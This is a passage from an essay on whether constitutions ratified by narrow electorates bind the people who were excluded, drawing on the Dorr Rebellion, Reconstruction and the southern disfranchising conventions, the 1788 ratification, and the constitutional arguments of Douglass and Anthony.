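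The association put this constitution to a vote over three days in December 1841. According to the ballot wording in the trial record of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Luther v. Borden*, each voter signed a statement that he was an American citizen, was 21 and had his permanent home in the state, and said whether he could vote under the existing law. He did not have to state his race. But the constitutional historian Patrick Conley writes in Providence College's *The People's Constitution* (2020) that the vote was open to those whom the new constitution would enfranchise, which would have excluded Black men.

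Conley gives the result as 13,944 to 52. (A description of a surviving ballot from Providence College gives 13,895 yes votes.) Supporters of the charter government boycotted the vote, yet turnout was the highest in the state's history. Because voters stated on the ballot whether they were qualified under existing law, the organizers could claim a majority of both the existing electorate and the broader one.

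| Electorate | Estimated size | Votes cast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult white men | 23,142 | 13,996 | 60% |
| Men with the vote under the charter | Somewhat under 10,000 | 4,960 | About half |

The first claim is fairly strong. About one yes vote in six would have to be false before supporters fell below half of the adult white men. The second claim is too close to settle, since a small change in the estimated number of legal voters would reverse it. The organizers had counted the ballots themselves. A legislator proposed a committee to determine how many people had voted, but the House rejected the proposal.

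The charter government maintained that only the law could determine who might vote on a constitution, and it had called a rival convention elected by the existing voters alone. In January 1842, however, it undercut this position by passing an act that let everyone who would gain the vote under that convention's draft vote on the draft. Like Dorr's supporters, it had now used a constitution that was not yet law to decide who could approve it. The draft lost in March by 8,689 to 8,013, partly because Dorr's supporters voted against it. Of the 16,702 people who voted, more than 6,000 had no vote under the ordinary rules.

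Dorr's supporters elected him governor in April, so the state had two governments. In May he led an attack on the state arsenal, but his two cannons failed to fire. A second gathering of armed supporters dispersed in June. About 200 Black men served in the militia that opposed him.

The charter government then called another convention and, for the first time in twenty years, let Black men vote for delegates. The convention's constitution passed in November 1842 by 7,024 to 51, with Dorr's side now boycotting the vote. According to Providence College's *The Law & Order Constitution*, Black Rhode Islanders received a separate referendum on their right to vote as a reward for their help against the rebellion. BlackPast reports that voters refused to limit the franchise to white men. Native-born men without property could vote in most elections if they paid a dollar in tax or served a day in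 the militia. Naturalized citizens, many of them Irish, still needed $134 worth of land to vote until 1888.

The constitution that took effect in 1843 had about half as many recorded supporters as Dorr's. Unlike his, it gave Black men the vote, but it restricted voting by immigrants more. No one could tell from the number of approvals which constitution had the broader franchise.

### Luther v. Borden

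On 29 June 1842, militiamen serving the charter government broke into the house of Martin Luther, a supporter of Dorr, to arrest him. Luther sued them for trespass. If the People's Constitution had become law, the charter government had lost its authority and the militiamen had no right to enter. Luther's lawyers offered to prove that the constitution had become law, using the original ballots, the registers of voters and the testimony of everyone who had voted. The trial court refused to hear this evidence.

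The Supreme Court agreed in *Luther v. Borden* (1849). Chief Justice Roger Taney pointed out that to count the votes, a court would first need a rule for who was entitled to vote on the constitution. Most of Dorr's votes would not count under the charter's rule, and using the new constitution's rule would assume the answer to the case. The court could not supply a rule of its own, because its job was "to expound the law, not to make it".

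Taney also expected conflicting verdicts, because a jury would have to decide as a question of fact whether most citizens had approved the constitution, and its verdict would not bind the parties to the next lawsuit. If the charter government turned out to have been unlawful, its taxes, court judgments and officers' salaries for that year would all be open to challenge.

He concluded that the decision belonged to the political branches. The Constitution guarantees every state "a republican form of government", so Congress had to decide which government was the established one. Congress had also authorized the president to help a state suppress an insurrection, so the president had to decide who the state's governor was. President John Tyler had recognized the charter governor and prepared to send troops if necessary.

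The argument about counting is persuasive, and it is an early statement of a problem that political theorists took up much later, that a vote cannot settle who is entitled to take part in it. But by declining to decide between the two governments, the Court in effect chose the charter government, because judges were to follow whichever government the political branches recognized, and those branches had recognized the one that was winning. If Dorr's cannons had fired and Congress had seated his senators, the same reasoning would have required judges to treat the People's Constitution as law.

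Taney summarized Dorr's text as giving the vote to "every male citizen", leaving out the word "white". The omission did not affect his reasoning, but it makes the electorate sound broader than it was. Luther's own lawyers claimed only that a majority of "free white male citizens" had the right to replace the government.

### Congress creates an electorate, 1867

*Luther v. Borden* left Congress to decide which government of a state was legitimate, and Congress used that power after the Civil War. Ten southern states had formed new governments with all-white electorates. In the Reconstruction Acts of 1867, Congress put these states under military authority and ordered the army to register a new electorate.

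Upham's *The "Black and Tan Conventions," Diverse Originalism, and the Fourteenth Amendment* sets out the rules for registering voters. ("Black and Tan Conventions" was a hostile nickname for conventions with both Black and white delegates.) Male citizens aged 21 or older could register, whatever their "race, color, or previous condition", if they had lived in the state for a year and swore to support the Constitution and encourage others to do so. Women were still excluded, as were some prominent former Confederates.

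This electorate chose the delegates to each state's convention and then voted on the constitution they drafted. That constitution had to preserve the vote for everyone qualified to choose delegates, and the legislature elected under it had to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before the state could return to Congress. Black men made up a majority of the registered voters across the ten states, and more than 60 per cent in Louisiana, South Carolina and Alabama. They were a large majority of the delegates in South Carolina and a substantial minority everywhere else.

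Upham argues that the conventions could not have succeeded without Black voters, because there were too few loyal white voters. Black voters turned out despite widespread terrorism against them. Before the war, the law had not counted most of them as members of the political community.

Congress first required at least half of the registered voters to take part in the vote on a constitution. White opponents in Alabama exploited this rule in February 1868 by staying home, and the constitution failed for lack of turnout despite a vote of about 71,000 to 1,000 in favor. Congress, which had also set the electorate, then changed the requirement to a majority of votes cast and readmitted Alabama anyway.

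The new voters rejected some of what the conventions wrote. In June 1868, Mississippi voters rejected their state's first draft by 63,860 to 56,231, largely because it would have taken the vote from many former Confederates. The next year they voted on those clauses separately, struck them out, and approved the rest.

More of the governed could vote on these constitutions than on any earlier constitution in the South. Southern white opponents called them foreign impositions, and Congress and the army did choose the electorate. Most white southerners would have chosen a different one, but the electorate they preferred had shut out more than half of the adult men in some states.

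### The disfranchising conventions, 1890–1902

White Democrats regained control of the southern states in the 1870s, often through violence and fraud. From 1890 they called new conventions to make the removal of Black voters permanent. The Fifteenth Amendment prohibited explicit racial restrictions on voting, so the conventions adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and long residence requirements, which local officials could apply selectively.

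If these conventions submitted their work to the existing voters, they would be asking thousands of Black men, and many poor white ones, to vote away their own rights. Southern leaders already had a way to avoid such a vote. *Direct Democracy, Constitutional Reform, and Political Inequality in Post-Colonial America* (Chacón and Jensen 2020) compares how states changed their constitutions before the Civil War. Northern states came to require a popular vote, while southern states kept it optional. Chacón and Jensen argue that slaveholding elites wanted to be able to bypass the statewide electorate when an issue divided voters over slavery. About a tenth of the region's adult white men owned nearly 90 per cent of its enslaved people, and legislative districts often favored the areas where these slaveholders lived.

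During the secession crisis of 1861, secessionist candidates for convention delegate won about 50 per cent of the vote in Georgia, 52 per cent in Louisiana and 56 per cent in Alabama. Georgia's convention rejected a proposal to let the voters ratify its decision, and none of the three states held a referendum on leaving the Union.

Mississippi's convention of 1890 had 134 delegates, only one of whom, Isaiah Montgomery, was Black. It declared the new constitution in force on 1 November without a popular vote. The state's supreme court rejected a challenge to this, holding that the convention needed nobody's approval. By 1892, fewer than 9,000 of roughly 147,000 Black men of voting age were registered. The act that readmitted Mississippi in 1870 had forbidden the state to take the vote from the men who then had it, but Congress did not act.

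Alabama held a vote on its new constitution in November 1901. John Knox, the president of the all-white convention that drafted it, had opened the convention by saying that the aim was "to establish white supremacy in this State" within the limits of federal law. The official result was 108,613 to 81,734 in favor. The winning margin came entirely from the Black Belt, a band of plantation counties where most inhabitants were Black.

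| Counties | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve Black Belt counties | 36,224 | 5,471 |
| The rest of Alabama | 72,389 | 76,263 |

Three of the twelve counties, Dallas, Hale and Wilcox, reported 17,475 votes in favor and 508 against, though they had only about 5,600 white men of voting age. If the count was accurate, around 12,000 Black men in those three counties voted to give up their right to vote. It is much more likely that officials invented the votes or recorded them falsely. Without the twelve counties, the constitution would have failed. Two years later, fewer than 3,000 of Alabama's 181,000 Black men of voting age were registered.

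Virginia's Democrats had promised to submit their constitution to the voters, but the convention proclaimed it in 1902 without a referendum, partly because many delegates feared that voters would reject it. The number of Virginians voting in presidential elections fell from about 264,000 in 1900 to about 130,000 in 1904.

Virginia's highest court upheld the constitution the following year. The court reasoned that the state's officials had sworn to support it and that the people had accepted it by registering and voting under it. This reasoning is close to the view that a constitution's legal standing rests on present acceptance. But the evidence of acceptance came from the people the constitution still allowed to register, and a Black man whom a registrar had turned away could not show by his vote that he rejected it.

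These cases suggest what helped outsiders get good treatment from partial electorates, although a few chosen cases cannot show how often they got it. South Australian women could threaten to vote no, Black Rhode Islanders could offer military help, and Indians without a vote had a mass movement that had already promised them the vote. Black southerners had the vote in 1890, at least on paper, but no longer had a government willing to protect it.

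## Whether approval by some can bind the rest

The most familiar argument for the authority of the American Constitution is short:

1. A constitution binds a country if the people have approved it.
2. The American people approved the Constitution in 1787–1790.
3. The Constitution therefore binds the United States.

This is an argument from popular sovereignty, the idea that final political authority belongs to the people. Wilson and Madison relied on it during the ratification debates. Fox (2016), in *Counterpublic Originalism and the Exclusionary Critique*, describes it as one of the central justifications for originalism today. Suppose a court strikes down a recent act of Congress because it conflicts with a clause from 1788, and critics call the ruling undemocratic. An originalist can answer that the people themselves made the Constitution, while only their representatives made the law.

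The argument works only if "the people" means the same group throughout. In the invented community where 140 of 500 adults could vote on a constitution, "the people" might mean all 500. Their approval would be a good reason to treat the constitution as binding, but they never gave it. If "the people" means the 140 voters, their approval can be documented, but the other 360 can ask why it should bind them. Stein points out that if the people are whoever was entitled to ratify, thirteen state governors could have ratified the Constitution among themselves and called it the work of the people.

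### Exclusion and the dead hand

In 1998 the law professor Michael McConnell called it "beside the point" that women and Black Americans had no vote in 1787, because "No one now alive was represented in 1787." He treated complaints about their exclusion as a version of the dead-hand problem, the objection that people long dead should not rule the living.

Objecting to being bound by the dead is different from objecting to being bound without a vote. A Virginia widow in July 1788 could make only the second objection, since the delegates who had ratified a few weeks earlier were alive. If every adult had voted in 1788, nobody could complain of exclusion, but Americans today could still ask why their ancestors' choice should limit theirs. A will raises the same two issues, and the law lets a man's will dispose of his own house after his death but not his neighbor's.

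The exclusion objection is therefore that the people did not approve the Constitution, and the dead-hand objection is that their approval could not last this long. Stein adds that McConnell's remark is odd for an originalist. If nobody now alive was represented in 1787, that is a further reason to doubt that that year's decision should override laws made now.

### Whom the ratifiers could speak for

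Stein looks for features of the ratification that might make it the work of the whole people despite the restricted franchise. The constitutional scholars Bruce Ackerman and Keith Whittington have suggested several, including that Americans can debate a constitution more seriously than ordinary laws, that one body drafts the text and others approve it, and that approval takes more than a simple majority. Whittington even counts it in the Constitution's favor that its supporters may have won only a minority of the popular vote, since they would then have had to persuade delegates who had come to vote no.

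Stein answers that these features matter only as signs that a decision reflects what the public wants, and that a serious debate among a small part of the public is a poor sign of this. He concludes that even the "most trivial and obscure contemporary federal statute" has a better claim to be the people's work than the Constitution of 1788 had.

This comparison is a little unfair to the ratifiers. Voters in 1787 and 1788 chose delegates to decide a single question, while voters today choose members of Congress for many reasons and have never heard of most of the statutes Congress passes. Stein admits in a footnote that the focus on a single question made ratification somewhat like a referendum. But that focus did not help people who were not allowed to vote.

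Stein's other argument concerns slavery itself. Popular sovereignty requires a single people with a common will. Whittington, following Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writes that an outvoted minority belongs to the people because it accepts the majority's law as its own. If it keeps rejecting that law, the two groups "do not form a single people". Stein applies this to masters and slaves and concludes that a slave society has no people in the required sense. This conclusion would hold even if the masters had let the slaves vote, but it depends on the idea of a collective will, which Stein himself finds somewhat mystical. A reader who rejects that idea can still accept his point about how few adults could vote.

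Milligan and Ross (2023), in *We (Who Are Not) the People*, argue that the procedure was flawed because the law barred whole groups from taking part. They see a "still-deeper substantive flaw" in that the men who did take part did not regard women and people of color as full members with equal rights, and so could not represent their interests.

The distinction matters because a flawed procedure can be harmless. A woman who breaks into her neighbor's house to shut off a burst pipe has no permission, but she does what he would want. Milligan and Ross deny that the ratifiers likewise did what the people they excluded would have wanted. They are plainly right about enslaved people. Their argument is weaker where virtual representation had some force, as when a farmer voted on a federal tariff that affected his wife too. They add that the same men wrote the rules for amending the Constitution,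 which made it very hard for a broader electorate to change their choices.

Milligan and Ross are mistaken about the procedure when they write that state legislatures selected the delegates to the ratifying conventions, leaving the few women and Black men with the vote at most an indirect influence. The legislatures chose the delegates to the Philadelphia convention, which wrote the Constitution, but voters elected the delegates who ratified it. A New Jersey widow worth £50, or a free Black taxpayer in North Carolina, could legally vote for those delegates directly. This correction makes the exclusion slightly less complete but does not affect the argument about substance, since so few people in either group could vote.

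### Amar's comparison with earlier votes

In *The Revolution and the Constitution*, Akhil Amar (2026) defends the ratification by comparing it with what came before. He writes that never before "had so many played so direct a role in deciding their collective fate". The Greek republics, Rome and Britain had never put a written constitution to a special popular vote. Americans had not voted on the Declaration of Independence, the state constitutions of 1776 or the Articles of Confederation either.

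Amar is probably right about the number of people, but his claim about directness is doubtful. Massachusetts towns had voted on the text of their own state constitution in 1780. Rhode Islanders voted on the federal Constitution in March 1788, while men in the other states voted only for delegates. Amar also repeats his claim about property tests in eight states, which is doubtful if it refers to voters.

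He adds that opponents of the Constitution could generally speak freely and that most of their defeats were fair. Pennsylvania fits this claim poorly. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how opponents stayed away from the state assembly in September 1787 to keep it from calling a convention. A constable dragged two of them into the chamber to complete the quorum. Robert Whitehill, who objected to the haste, estimated that not one Pennsylvanian in twenty had read the document. Ebenezer Bowman, a delegate to the state's convention, later admitted that he had "carefully avoided" letting people in his area know that anyone objected to it. Some eligible men therefore voted after hearing only one side.

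Even a perfect election in 1788 would not solve the main problem, which is that originalists want that vote to override the laws of legislatures that nearly all adults can now elect. For that purpose, as Stein argues, the vote has to compare well with elections today, and it does not. Amar's comparison shows only that the founders consulted more people than earlier governments had and that the Constitution had a better claim to popular approval than the Articles.

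Judging the founders by the standards of their own time would not remove every objection either. Amar himself notes that much of the North had taken steps to abolish slavery before the Philadelphia convention met, so a critic in 1787 could already have objected to a constitution that protected slavery.

### Supermajorities without the excluded

In *Originalism and the Good Constitution*, the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend the Constitution by its likely results. They argue that a text approved by supermajorities has unusually wide support and so tends to promote the welfare of the greatest number. Supporters of a proposal must win over many of its opponents, who can insist on removing whatever would hurt them most. They conclude that courts should keep to the original meaning because that is the meaning the voters' representatives evaluated.

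McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledge that the exclusion of women and Black Americans goes to "the theoretical heart" of the argument. A supermajority rule protects people by letting a large minority block a proposal, but only voters can do so. If a country has 1,000 adults and lets 200 of them vote on a constitution, the other 800 have no power to block it.

| Approval required | Yes votes needed | Share of all adults | No votes that would block it |
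|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 101 | 10% | 100 |
| Two thirds | 134 | 13% | 67 |
| Nine tenths | 180 | 18% | 21 |
| Unanimity | 200 | 20% | 1 |

If 200 of 1,000 adults can vote, a two-thirds rule lets 13 per cent of the adults adopt the constitution. The 800 without a vote cannot stop it even if they all oppose it, whatever share of voters the rule requires. If all 1,000 could vote, 334 could block it under the two-thirds rule. In founding-era America, the share of adults who could vote was probably closer to three in ten than two in ten, so two thirds of the electorate would have been about a fifth of all adults.

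A higher threshold gives more power to any group of voters willing to hold out. In 1787 such groups included the slaveholders of the lower South. John Rutledge of South Carolina told the Philadelphia convention that the Carolinas and Georgia would never accept the Constitution unless it left "their right to import slaves" alone, and the convention protected the trade until 1808. Stein observes that the clauses protecting the slave trade were the ones that most obviously came from the need for wide regional support. In seeking broad agreement, the convention added a harmful provision because the people it harmed were not among those who had to agree.

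It is also doubtful that a supermajority of the voters approved. Law and McGowan (2007), in *There Is Nothing Pragmatic About Originalism*, point out that Article VII required nine of thirteen states, with only a simple majority of delegates in each. They calculate that the same proportion today would be 35 of the 50 states. The 35 smallest states have less than a third of the population, so bare majorities there would come to under 17 per cent of the country's voters.

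Law and McGowan also show how a real supermajority can adopt something most people oppose. In their example, a country has three equally populous regions. Oldland opposes slavery and wants tariffs, Southland wants slavery and opposes tariffs, and Newland opposes both. Two thirds of the country oppose slavery and two thirds oppose tariffs. But if Oldland cares more about tariffs and Southland cares more about slavery, they can trade support and pass a constitution that protects both with two thirds of the vote.

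McGinnis and Rappaport respond to the exclusions by arguing that the amendments adopted after the Civil War gave Black Americans what they would have obtained in 1789 if they had been able to vote. They also see no strong evidence that the rest of the Constitution would have been systematically different, and think courts should follow it until someone produces such evidence.

Fox thinks it far more likely that slaves and slaveholders would have failed to agree on any constitution. He also finds McGinnis and Rappaport's argument inconsistent. They imagine that enslaved voters would have won abolition and equal rights in 1789, but they call it too speculative to ask what else those voters would have changed. The second question is easier, because historians know which clauses came from bargains over slavery. One was the three-fifths rule, which gave slave states extra votes for president.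 Fox doubts that the convention would have created the Electoral College without it.

Law and McGowan raise the most damaging objection. If a thought experiment can show what a properly inclusive supermajority would have approved, no actual vote is needed, and judges could also set aside the original meaning and ask what such a supermajority would approve today. McGinnis and Rappaport cannot accept this, because their case for original meaning depends on the special value of approval by real voters and delegates.

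### Barnett on justice without consent

The law professor Randy Barnett agrees that the vote of 1788 could not bind people who had no part in it, and he thinks no vote can bind people who have not consented. In *We the People*, Barnett (2014) argues that two people in a group of three cannot consent on behalf of the third unless she has made them her agents. If 99 per cent of American adults had approved the Constitution, their approval would not have counted as consent by the other 1 per cent. A wider franchise would therefore not have given the Constitution the authority that popular sovereignty is supposed to supply.

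Barnett bases that authority on justice. In his view, a law binds a person if it is necessary to protect the rights of others and does not violate her own. A burglar has to obey the law against burglary whether or not he voted for it, because he already had a duty to leave other people's property alone. A constitution is legitimate if its procedures give good assurance that laws will meet this standard.

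Barnett later connected this account to an older idea of popular sovereignty. In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), the Supreme Court let a citizen of one state sue another state. James Wilson, who had defended the Constitution in Pennsylvania and was by then a justice, wrote that the sovereign "must be found in the man". Barnett takes this to mean that each person is sovereign, so a government would need everyone's consent. Since no government obtains that, he asks what everyone could be presumed to accept, and answers that they would accept only powers that leave their fundamental rights intact. He cites Lysander Spooner, who wrote in 1845 that justice was the one principle everybody could be presumed to agree to.

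On this account, Barnett does not have to defend the franchise of 1788, but he gives up the claim that popular approval made the Constitution binding. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* objects that someone still has to decide what is just, and asks what entitles that person to impose the answer on everyone else. The objection is fair against a judge or founder who claims special insight. It is weaker against Barnett's theory as a whole, because the belief that people should govern themselves is also a moral claim that nobody put to a vote.

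A bigger difficulty is that many constitutional choices violate nobody's rights whichever way they go. Justice does not determine whether a president should serve four years or seven, or whether the legislature should have one chamber or two. Someone has to choose, and an adult who must live with the choice has a complaint if others make it without asking her.

An outvoted man and an excluded woman were in different positions, though Barnett's account also treats them alike because neither consented. A Massachusetts man who opposed the Constitution could argue against it in his town meeting and vote for a delegate who agreed with him. His side lost the convention by 187 to 168, so ten switched votes would have changed the result. His wife could not vote. Even if no election can make the losers consent, it shows more respect to people who could vote and might have won than to people the law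 barred from voting.

### Authority in degrees

Perhaps approval by some of the people gives a constitution some authority. Fallon's distinction between minimal and ideal legitimacy allows for this, and so does a passage from Bruce Ackerman that Barnett quotes favorably. Ackerman asks only whether the Constitution is "good enough to warrant respectful and conscientious support". He looks at its past achievements, its methods for settling disputes and its openness to popular movements, so the original vote is at most one consideration among several.

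In the example of 1,000 adults, approval by 134 would give a constitution more authority than a king's decree has, but less than approval by 600 would. On this view, New York's ratification gained authority because the state dropped its property test, even though it still did not consult everyone. Stein could accept most of this view, since he objects only to letting the vote of 1788 override a modern statute.

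Authority based on approval does not spread evenly over a population. Approval by 13 per cent of adults does not give each excluded adult 13 per cent of a duty to obey a constitution. The vote may give voters a strong reason to obey, and may give a farmer's wife a weaker one on matters where her husband's interests matched hers, but it gives an enslaved man no reason at all. A useful account of degrees of authority would have to treat each person and each clause separately, and it would not produce a single score for the whole Constitution.

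A judge must either enforce a clause or decline to, but the clause's degree of authority could still affect how good a reason the judge needs for departing from its original meaning. A clause that voters adopted at the expense of people who had no vote would then deserve less deference than one that treated voters and nonvoters alike.

### The fugitive slave clause

Article IV of the Constitution barred states from freeing a person "held to Service or Labour" in another state who escaped into theirs, and required that the person "be delivered up" to whoever was entitled to the labor. Suppose a woman escapes from slavery in Maryland in 1790 and reaches Massachusetts, where slavery has ended. Does the Constitution's ratification give her any duty to go back?

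Amar's comparison gives her no reason to accept the clause as binding, since it shows only that more men voted on it than had ever voted on anything like it before. Amar does not claim otherwise, and he calls the Constitution much more favorable to slavery than most people realize.

The supermajority argument is no stronger, because the people harmed by the clause had no vote. Law and McGowan doubt that Black Americans would have endorsed it. But the vote alone might not have protected enslaved people, who were about 18 per cent of the population, because defeating a proposal under a two-thirds rule takes more than a third of the votes. They would have needed allies, perhaps among the many white voters who opposed the Constitution for other reasons, but those voters could also have settled for a bargain that left slavery alone.

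McGinnis and Rappaport argue that an attempt to eliminate slavery would have defeated any constitution, and that Black Americans would probably have been no better off under separate regional governments. Stein replies that they first argued that the process produced good provisions and now argue that the bad ones were better than no constitution. He also suggests that without a fugitive slave clause, a separate southern confederacy might have been weaker and slavery might have ended sooner. In that case Massachusetts would have had no constitutional duty to return the woman from Maryland. Nobody can know which history would have been better, but even if the bargain was wise enough for northern delegates to accept, that would not give her a reason to return to slavery.

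Barnett's standard gives the clearest answer. The clause could not bind her because it violated her rights and was not necessary to protect anyone else's. This would be true even if 99 adults in 100 had approved it. A theory of degrees can reach the same answer, but only if it allows the clause to have no authority over her while the rest of the Constitution has some authority over other people.

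The clause is an easy case for a theory based on justice because it was so plainly unjust. It shows that popular approval is sometimes not enough to create a duty, but approval may still matter when a community has to choose between two reasonable ways of electing a president.

### Authorization, evidence and a check on rulers

People who value ratification may want it for different reasons, and exclusion does not damage them all equally.

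Ratification can authorize a government to act, as a client authorizes a lawyer. A narrow franchise weakens this use of ratification the most. The voters could authorize the new government to act for themselves and for anyone who had appointed them as agents, but women, poor men and enslaved people had made no such appointment. Virtual representation might fill part of the gap where their interests matched the voters', but the government's authority over them would then rest mainly on the shared interest rather than the vote.

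Ratification can also provide evidence that a constitution is good. Hundreds of delegates examined the text, and many arrived hostile to it. Their approval is some evidence that the new taxing power would not ruin farmers, since many voters were farmers and would have suffered if it did. It is no evidence that the fugitive slave clause was fair to slaves, who could not vote. The evidence is also weaker where delegates, like Ebenezer Bowman, kept the objections from the voters.

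Ratification by a limited electorate is easiest to defend as a check on the people who write a constitution and expect to govern under it. Amar argues that the need to win a popular vote led the Philadelphia delegates to include features that ordinary voters would like, such as salaries for members of Congress, a regular census to keep representation fair, and no property qualification for federal office. In an essay excerpted by History News Network, he adds that the best criticisms of the draft soon became the Bill of Rights. Those ten amendments limited what the federal government could do to anyone it recognized as having rights, so men's suspicion of their rulers gave free women some protection too.

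This protection covered only the powers that voters distrusted. They worried about a distant Congress and a standing army, and had much less reason to worry about the power of husbands or slaveholders. Many voters were themselves the rulers of enslaved people, and a check on the national government could leave those voters freer to do as they liked. Madison recognized a version of this problem when he told Congress, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that liberty in the United States was in greater danger from "the abuse of the community" than from the legislature.

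### Constitutional readings by people without a vote

People who had no part in approving a constitution could still read it and argue about what it meant. Fox uses the term "counterpublics" for communities that are shut out of official politics and develop political ideas in their own meetings and newspapers. Most originalists now look for the meaning the public gave a text when it became law. Fox objects that no single public existed, and argues that originalists who describe "the" public meaning are usually describing how politically powerful white men understood the words.

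Fox's evidence comes from conventions that Black Americans held around the end of the Civil War, including a national one in Syracuse, New York, and one in South Carolina in 1865. They debated citizenship, equal protection and the right to bear arms. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court cited the South Carolina convention when it applied the Second Amendment to the states. According to Fox, the Court had never before cited a nineteenth-century Black convention. He thinks the Court used the source too narrowly, as support for an individual right to own guns. He reads the conventions as connecting that right to their demands for equal protection and equal citizenship.

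Such readings would be harder to recover for 1787. Hannah Corbin's complaint and Abigail Adams's letter show that some women had thought about consent and representation, but both wrote before the Constitution existed. Native leaders discussed the new government, though mostly as outsiders deciding whether to trust it. Enslaved people left far fewer records than the delegates who wrote about them.

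Fox's proposal would give excluded groups some influence over what the Constitution means, but it would not show that they approved it. A freedman who found a promise of equality in the text was making the best use he could of a law that others had written. The members of a counterpublic also did not always agree. At South Carolina's 1868 constitutional convention, the Black leader Francis Cardozo expected separate schools to continue because many Black and white families wanted them, and other Black delegates disagreed. Fox accepts that interpreters who take such sources seriously will have to stop looking for a single fixed meaning. Many originalists would consider that a serious loss, since they turned to original meaning hoping it would give judges definite answers.

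## Whether later inclusion repairs a founding that left people out

Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870 and women in 1920, although southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. People whose ancestors had no say in 1788 have since voted, sued and held office under the Constitution and helped amend it. Perhaps by doing so they accepted it as their own.

The more someone would have suffered by refusing, the less any of these acts shows that they accepted the constitution. People living under a constitution that excluded them were often closer to a man handing his wallet to a robber than to a customer buying a coat she could have left in the shop, though some could have refused with less harm to themselves than others.

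### Voting under the constitution

American abolitionists disagreed about whether voting meant accepting the Constitution. The followers of William Lloyd Garrison, a Boston editor, thought it did. They regarded the Constitution as a bargain with slavery and wanted the free states to leave the Union, under the slogan "No Union with Slaveholders." George Thompson, Garrison's leading British ally, argued their case in Glasgow in February 1860, in a speech published as *Lecture on the Constitution of the United States*. He relied on the clauses about the slave trade, escaped slaves and the three-fifths count, and on Congress's power to call out the militia against insurrections, which he took to include slave revolts.

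Frederick Douglass answered him in the same city a month later. Douglass had escaped from slavery in 1838, and the Garrisonians were the first abolitionists he met. In *The American Constitution and the Slave*, the text of his Glasgow speech, he recalls taking all they told him "as gospel" until he started a newspaper and had to re-examine his opinions to fill its columns. By the 1850s, according to the National Constitution Center, he had his own understanding of the Constitution.

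Douglass said the Garrisonians refused to vote or hold office under the Constitution and denounced anyone who did as pro-slavery. He wanted abolitionists to vote their own side into power. He argued that the northern states had helped to enslave people and could not end their responsibility by leaving the Union, just as a pirate who has shared in a robbery does not do his duty by taking to the longboat and shouting "No union with pirates!" The pirate has to return the stolen property.

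Douglass has the stronger argument. If abolitionists did not vote, slaveholders would find it easier to keep control of the government, and enslaved people would suffer for it. A man who votes to prevent that shows which officials he wants, but his vote does not show that he accepts the constitution under which he elects them. The same is true of a Black woman who registered in Alabama after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. She could not choose a different constitution on any ballot, and staying at home would have left the choice of sheriff to the people who had kept her from voting.

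The vote matters more for the power it gives than as a sign of consent. A constitution that lets all adults change the laws they live under deserves more respect than one that does not, and Stein argues for this reason that ending the original exclusions raised the Constitution's moral legitimacy. This would be true even if no new voter thought of her vote as consent.

### Claiming rights from the text

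Douglass also argued that the Constitution protected enslaved people, though slaveholders invoked it to justify holding them. He first distinguished the text from its framers' intentions. The Philadelphia delegates had met behind closed doors, and no record of their debates appeared for about thirty years, so he reasoned that the people could have adopted only the text, which never mentions slaves or slavery. He then borrowed a Supreme Court rule that a legislature must express any intention to override fundamental rights "with irresistible clearness".

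Douglass applied these rules to Thompson's clauses. He argued that an enslaved man could make no contract and so could not owe the "service or labour" mentioned in the fugitive clause, which covered only people such as indentured servants. The slave-trade clause had expired in 1808. A president with the power to suppress insurrections could remove their cause by freeing the slaves. In his reading, even the three-fifths clause favored freedom, because a state that abolished slavery would have its whole population counted. The preamble began "we the people", which he took to mean all the human inhabitants, "not we the white people".

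Some of this is poor history. Douglass's editors note that the fugitive clause clearly referred to slaves. Douglass believed that the delegates had reworded it to exclude them, but he was thinking of a change to a different clause. The three-fifths rule also looks like a penalty on the slave states only when compared with counting every slave in full, since it benefited those states compared with counting none. Douglass could answer that the delegates' purposes didn't matter, because he was asking how an honest judge could interpret the words.

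Gowder (2019), in *Reconstituting We the People*, calls this way of arguing "claimant critique". A person demands inclusion in a community by appealing to values it already professes. Those who argue this way think the Constitution is worth keeping if Americans come to apply it to everyone. Douglass acknowledged that they had not. In an 1852 Fourth of July speech, he repeatedly called his listeners "fellow-citizens" but told them, "This Fourth July is yours, not mine."

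A person can also use a law without accepting it. Gowder cites the law professor Dorothy Roberts's example of Black Panthers who surrounded police officers during an arrest, law books in hand, and demanded that they obey the law. The Panthers did not expect the officers to comply. Roberts refuses to call this faith in the Constitution, while Gowder thinks the Panthers would not have brought the books without some hope that the law had force. But people with no good defense often try a bad one. A fugitive from slavery who rejected the Constitution could lose his freedom by declining to invoke it in court.

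Black Pennsylvanians were unusually explicit about the conditions of their consent. In 1838 Robert Purvis and others asked the state's voters to reject a new constitution that limited the vote to white men. They pointed out that the convention of 1790 had struck out the word "white", and wrote that a government that took away their power to consent would be "a tyrannical usurpation which we will never cease to oppose". The voters approved the new constitution anyway. If Black men's earlier votes showed that they accepted the old constitution, this appeal showed just as clearly that they rejected the new one, but their rejection had no legal effect.

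Others argued that they had belonged to the people from the start and so needed no later admission. In 1865 a committee of Black citizens in Norfolk, Virginia, wrote that free people of color had been voters in every state except South Carolina when the Constitution was formed, and so were among those who "ordained and established" it. The claim holds for North Carolina and Pennsylvania, but Georgia and Virginia also barred Black voters at the time.

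Susan B. Anthony, a leader of the campaign for women's suffrage, made a still broader claim for women. She voted in the presidential election of 1872. According to the introduction to *Is It a Crime for Women to Vote?*, an excerpt from her defense, she was arrested, tried, convicted and fined $100. In *Is It a Crime for a U.S. Citizen to Vote?*, a version of the speech from April 1873, she maintained that it was not "we white male citizens" but "we the whole people, who formed this Union". This is wrong as an account of 1788, since women had no vote on the Constitution, except perhaps for a few in New Jersey.

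Anthony's legal argument did not depend on that history. Opponents said that constitutions referred to citizens as "he". She replied that New York's tax laws did too, so if the pronoun kept women from voting, it should also exempt them from paying taxes. In 1868 the Supreme Court had read "single man" in a land law to include an unmarried woman. Her answer was weaker on New York's constitution, which gave the vote to "every male citizen". She proposed treating the word "male" as having no effect.

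In the same speech, Anthony called the government "a hateful oligarchy of sex". Her position is consistent if a constitution is separate from the government acting under it, as Douglass insisted when he compared them to a compass and a ship. People who claim rights from a text commit themselves to its principles, at least as they read them, but doing so does not commit them to accepting the institutions that have interpreted it against them.

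### Obeying the law and not rebelling

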